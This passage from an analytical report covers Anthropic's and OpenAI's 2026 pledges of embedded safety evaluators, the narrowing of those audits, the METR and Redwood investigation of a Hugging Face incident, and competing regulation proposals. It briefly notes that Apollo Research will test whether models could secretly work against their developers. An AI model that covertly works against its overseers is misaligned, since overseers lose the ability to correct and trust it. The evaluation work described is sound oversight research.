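Outsiders could judge such delays better if independent evaluators worked inside the companies, which is partly why Amodei proposed embedding them. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared its members to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days.

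Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One proposal would have had employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped an evaluator from working at two developers at once.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and allow evaluators to disclose that it had made major redactions.

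Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also helps large companies adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Anthropic can also refuse to approve its reports. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

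Evaluators without such business ties still depend on developers for access. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had drafted and redacted the report with the risk in mind that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

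METR also worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge. It reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rivals would like to know how Anthropic speeds up its research, but the public has an equally strong reason to want the evidence, because Amodei gave the danger of this speed-up as a reason for slowing down.

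OpenAI promised auditors employee-like access, but it also dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. The blogger thezvi gives the ostensible reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and does not say whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made the promise. OpenAI may simply have enforced its confidentiality rules, but employees who saw colleagues dismissed over outside work may tell the next assessor less.

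On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader study.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
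- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

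| | Promised in September | Anthropic | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | About eleven weeks for METR | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Like an employee's | Employee-like, by its own account | Selected models, code, data and staff |
| Main subject | Whether the company keeps its safety commitments, among other things | Speed of AI progress, in METR's November report | Models' behaviour, and the tests and monitoring of it |
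| Publication | No editorial control by the company | Known evaluators decide, new firms need approval | Redactions, and some results stay private |

OpenAI says its agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, which may be right, but Altman had promised more. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide.

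Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain all the gaps. None of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Yet OpenAI has agreed to show assessors source code, training data and unreleased models, which would be far more valuable to a rival than a record of whether OpenAI ran the tests it had promised. That record could embarrass the company, and in California it could also be evidence of a violation. More charitably, OpenAI may have started with the technical questions it considers most urgent, since it calls these agreements a first phase.

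No law forced either company to make the September pledges, which is some evidence that they acted on principle. But both expected Congress to consider new rules, and a developer that already has evaluators can influence what legislators regard as normal. The pledges also required very little of the companies until they had to agree on terms with others, when they became less generous.

### The case for common rules

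Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a developer that is careful alone loses ground to the others. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause and repeated it in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. On 30 November OpenAI called for shared standards so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

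The companies want different kinds of rules. Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments before each large training run, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait. He also wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and be able to block a release. Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, instead propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and relax them as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they don't mention government either.

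In September, though, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules, reversing its earlier resistance to regulation. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI attributed the change to the recent jump in its models' capabilities. The call also came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when new rules had become more likely whatever OpenAI said.

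Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that would burden their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

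The proposals contain evidence both for and against the view that leading companies want to protect their position. Testing and embedded evaluators would take up a much larger share of a small company's income, making it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier. But OpenAI wants national rules to apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models, and to exempt open models. A compulsory wait would mainly delay the leading company and give the others time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that unless it expected to lose the lead soon.

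A leaked draft bill gives a stronger reason for doubt, because what a company asks legislators for in private is better evidence of its aims than an essay. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the government could have halted a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy official soon said that the company would revise the language on state laws, and by November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. He may have changed the company's position on reflection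 or because the draft became public.

The argument for common rules can be sound even if the companies benefit from it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rule that binds everyone would remove the leader's reason to cut safety. A sincere developer and a calculating one would both ask for such a rule, so asking for it is poor evidence of motive.

### What the costly cases do to the five predictions

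These cases are the strongest evidence against the prediction that developers weaken costly promises when rivals advance. Anthropic kept its two military limits at great expense, and it delayed a new model while Google was releasing several, although it had already dropped its formal pledge to pause. One could reply that the military limits lost Anthropic a customer rather than its technical lead, and that it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. The promise of employee-like access shrank within about ten weeks, but the companies' worries about secrecy explain that better than any rival's progress.

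The experience with evaluators supports the prediction that developers will accept audits and then narrow them. The audits were narrowed even more than the prediction implied, since they also left out OpenAI's compliance with its own rules, where trade secrets are a weak excuse. The prediction about scrutiny partly fits too. Public attention after the summer's incidents led companies to give assessors real access, but on narrower terms than they had promised.

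Anthropic's security work casts some doubt on the idea that useful measures spread without outside pressure. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues as part of the effort it described in November. Protecting its model weights had always been in its interest, yet it seems to have done much of this work only after the models became more dangerous and the public more alarmed.

It is too early to say whether incidents bring lasting controls, because the test period is two years and the first of these measures is only months old. But the prediction probably needs to include accidents at other developers. It was based on the assumption that a developer learns from accidents that hurt it, but Amodei changed his view of how fast the industry should move partly because of an accident at OpenAI.
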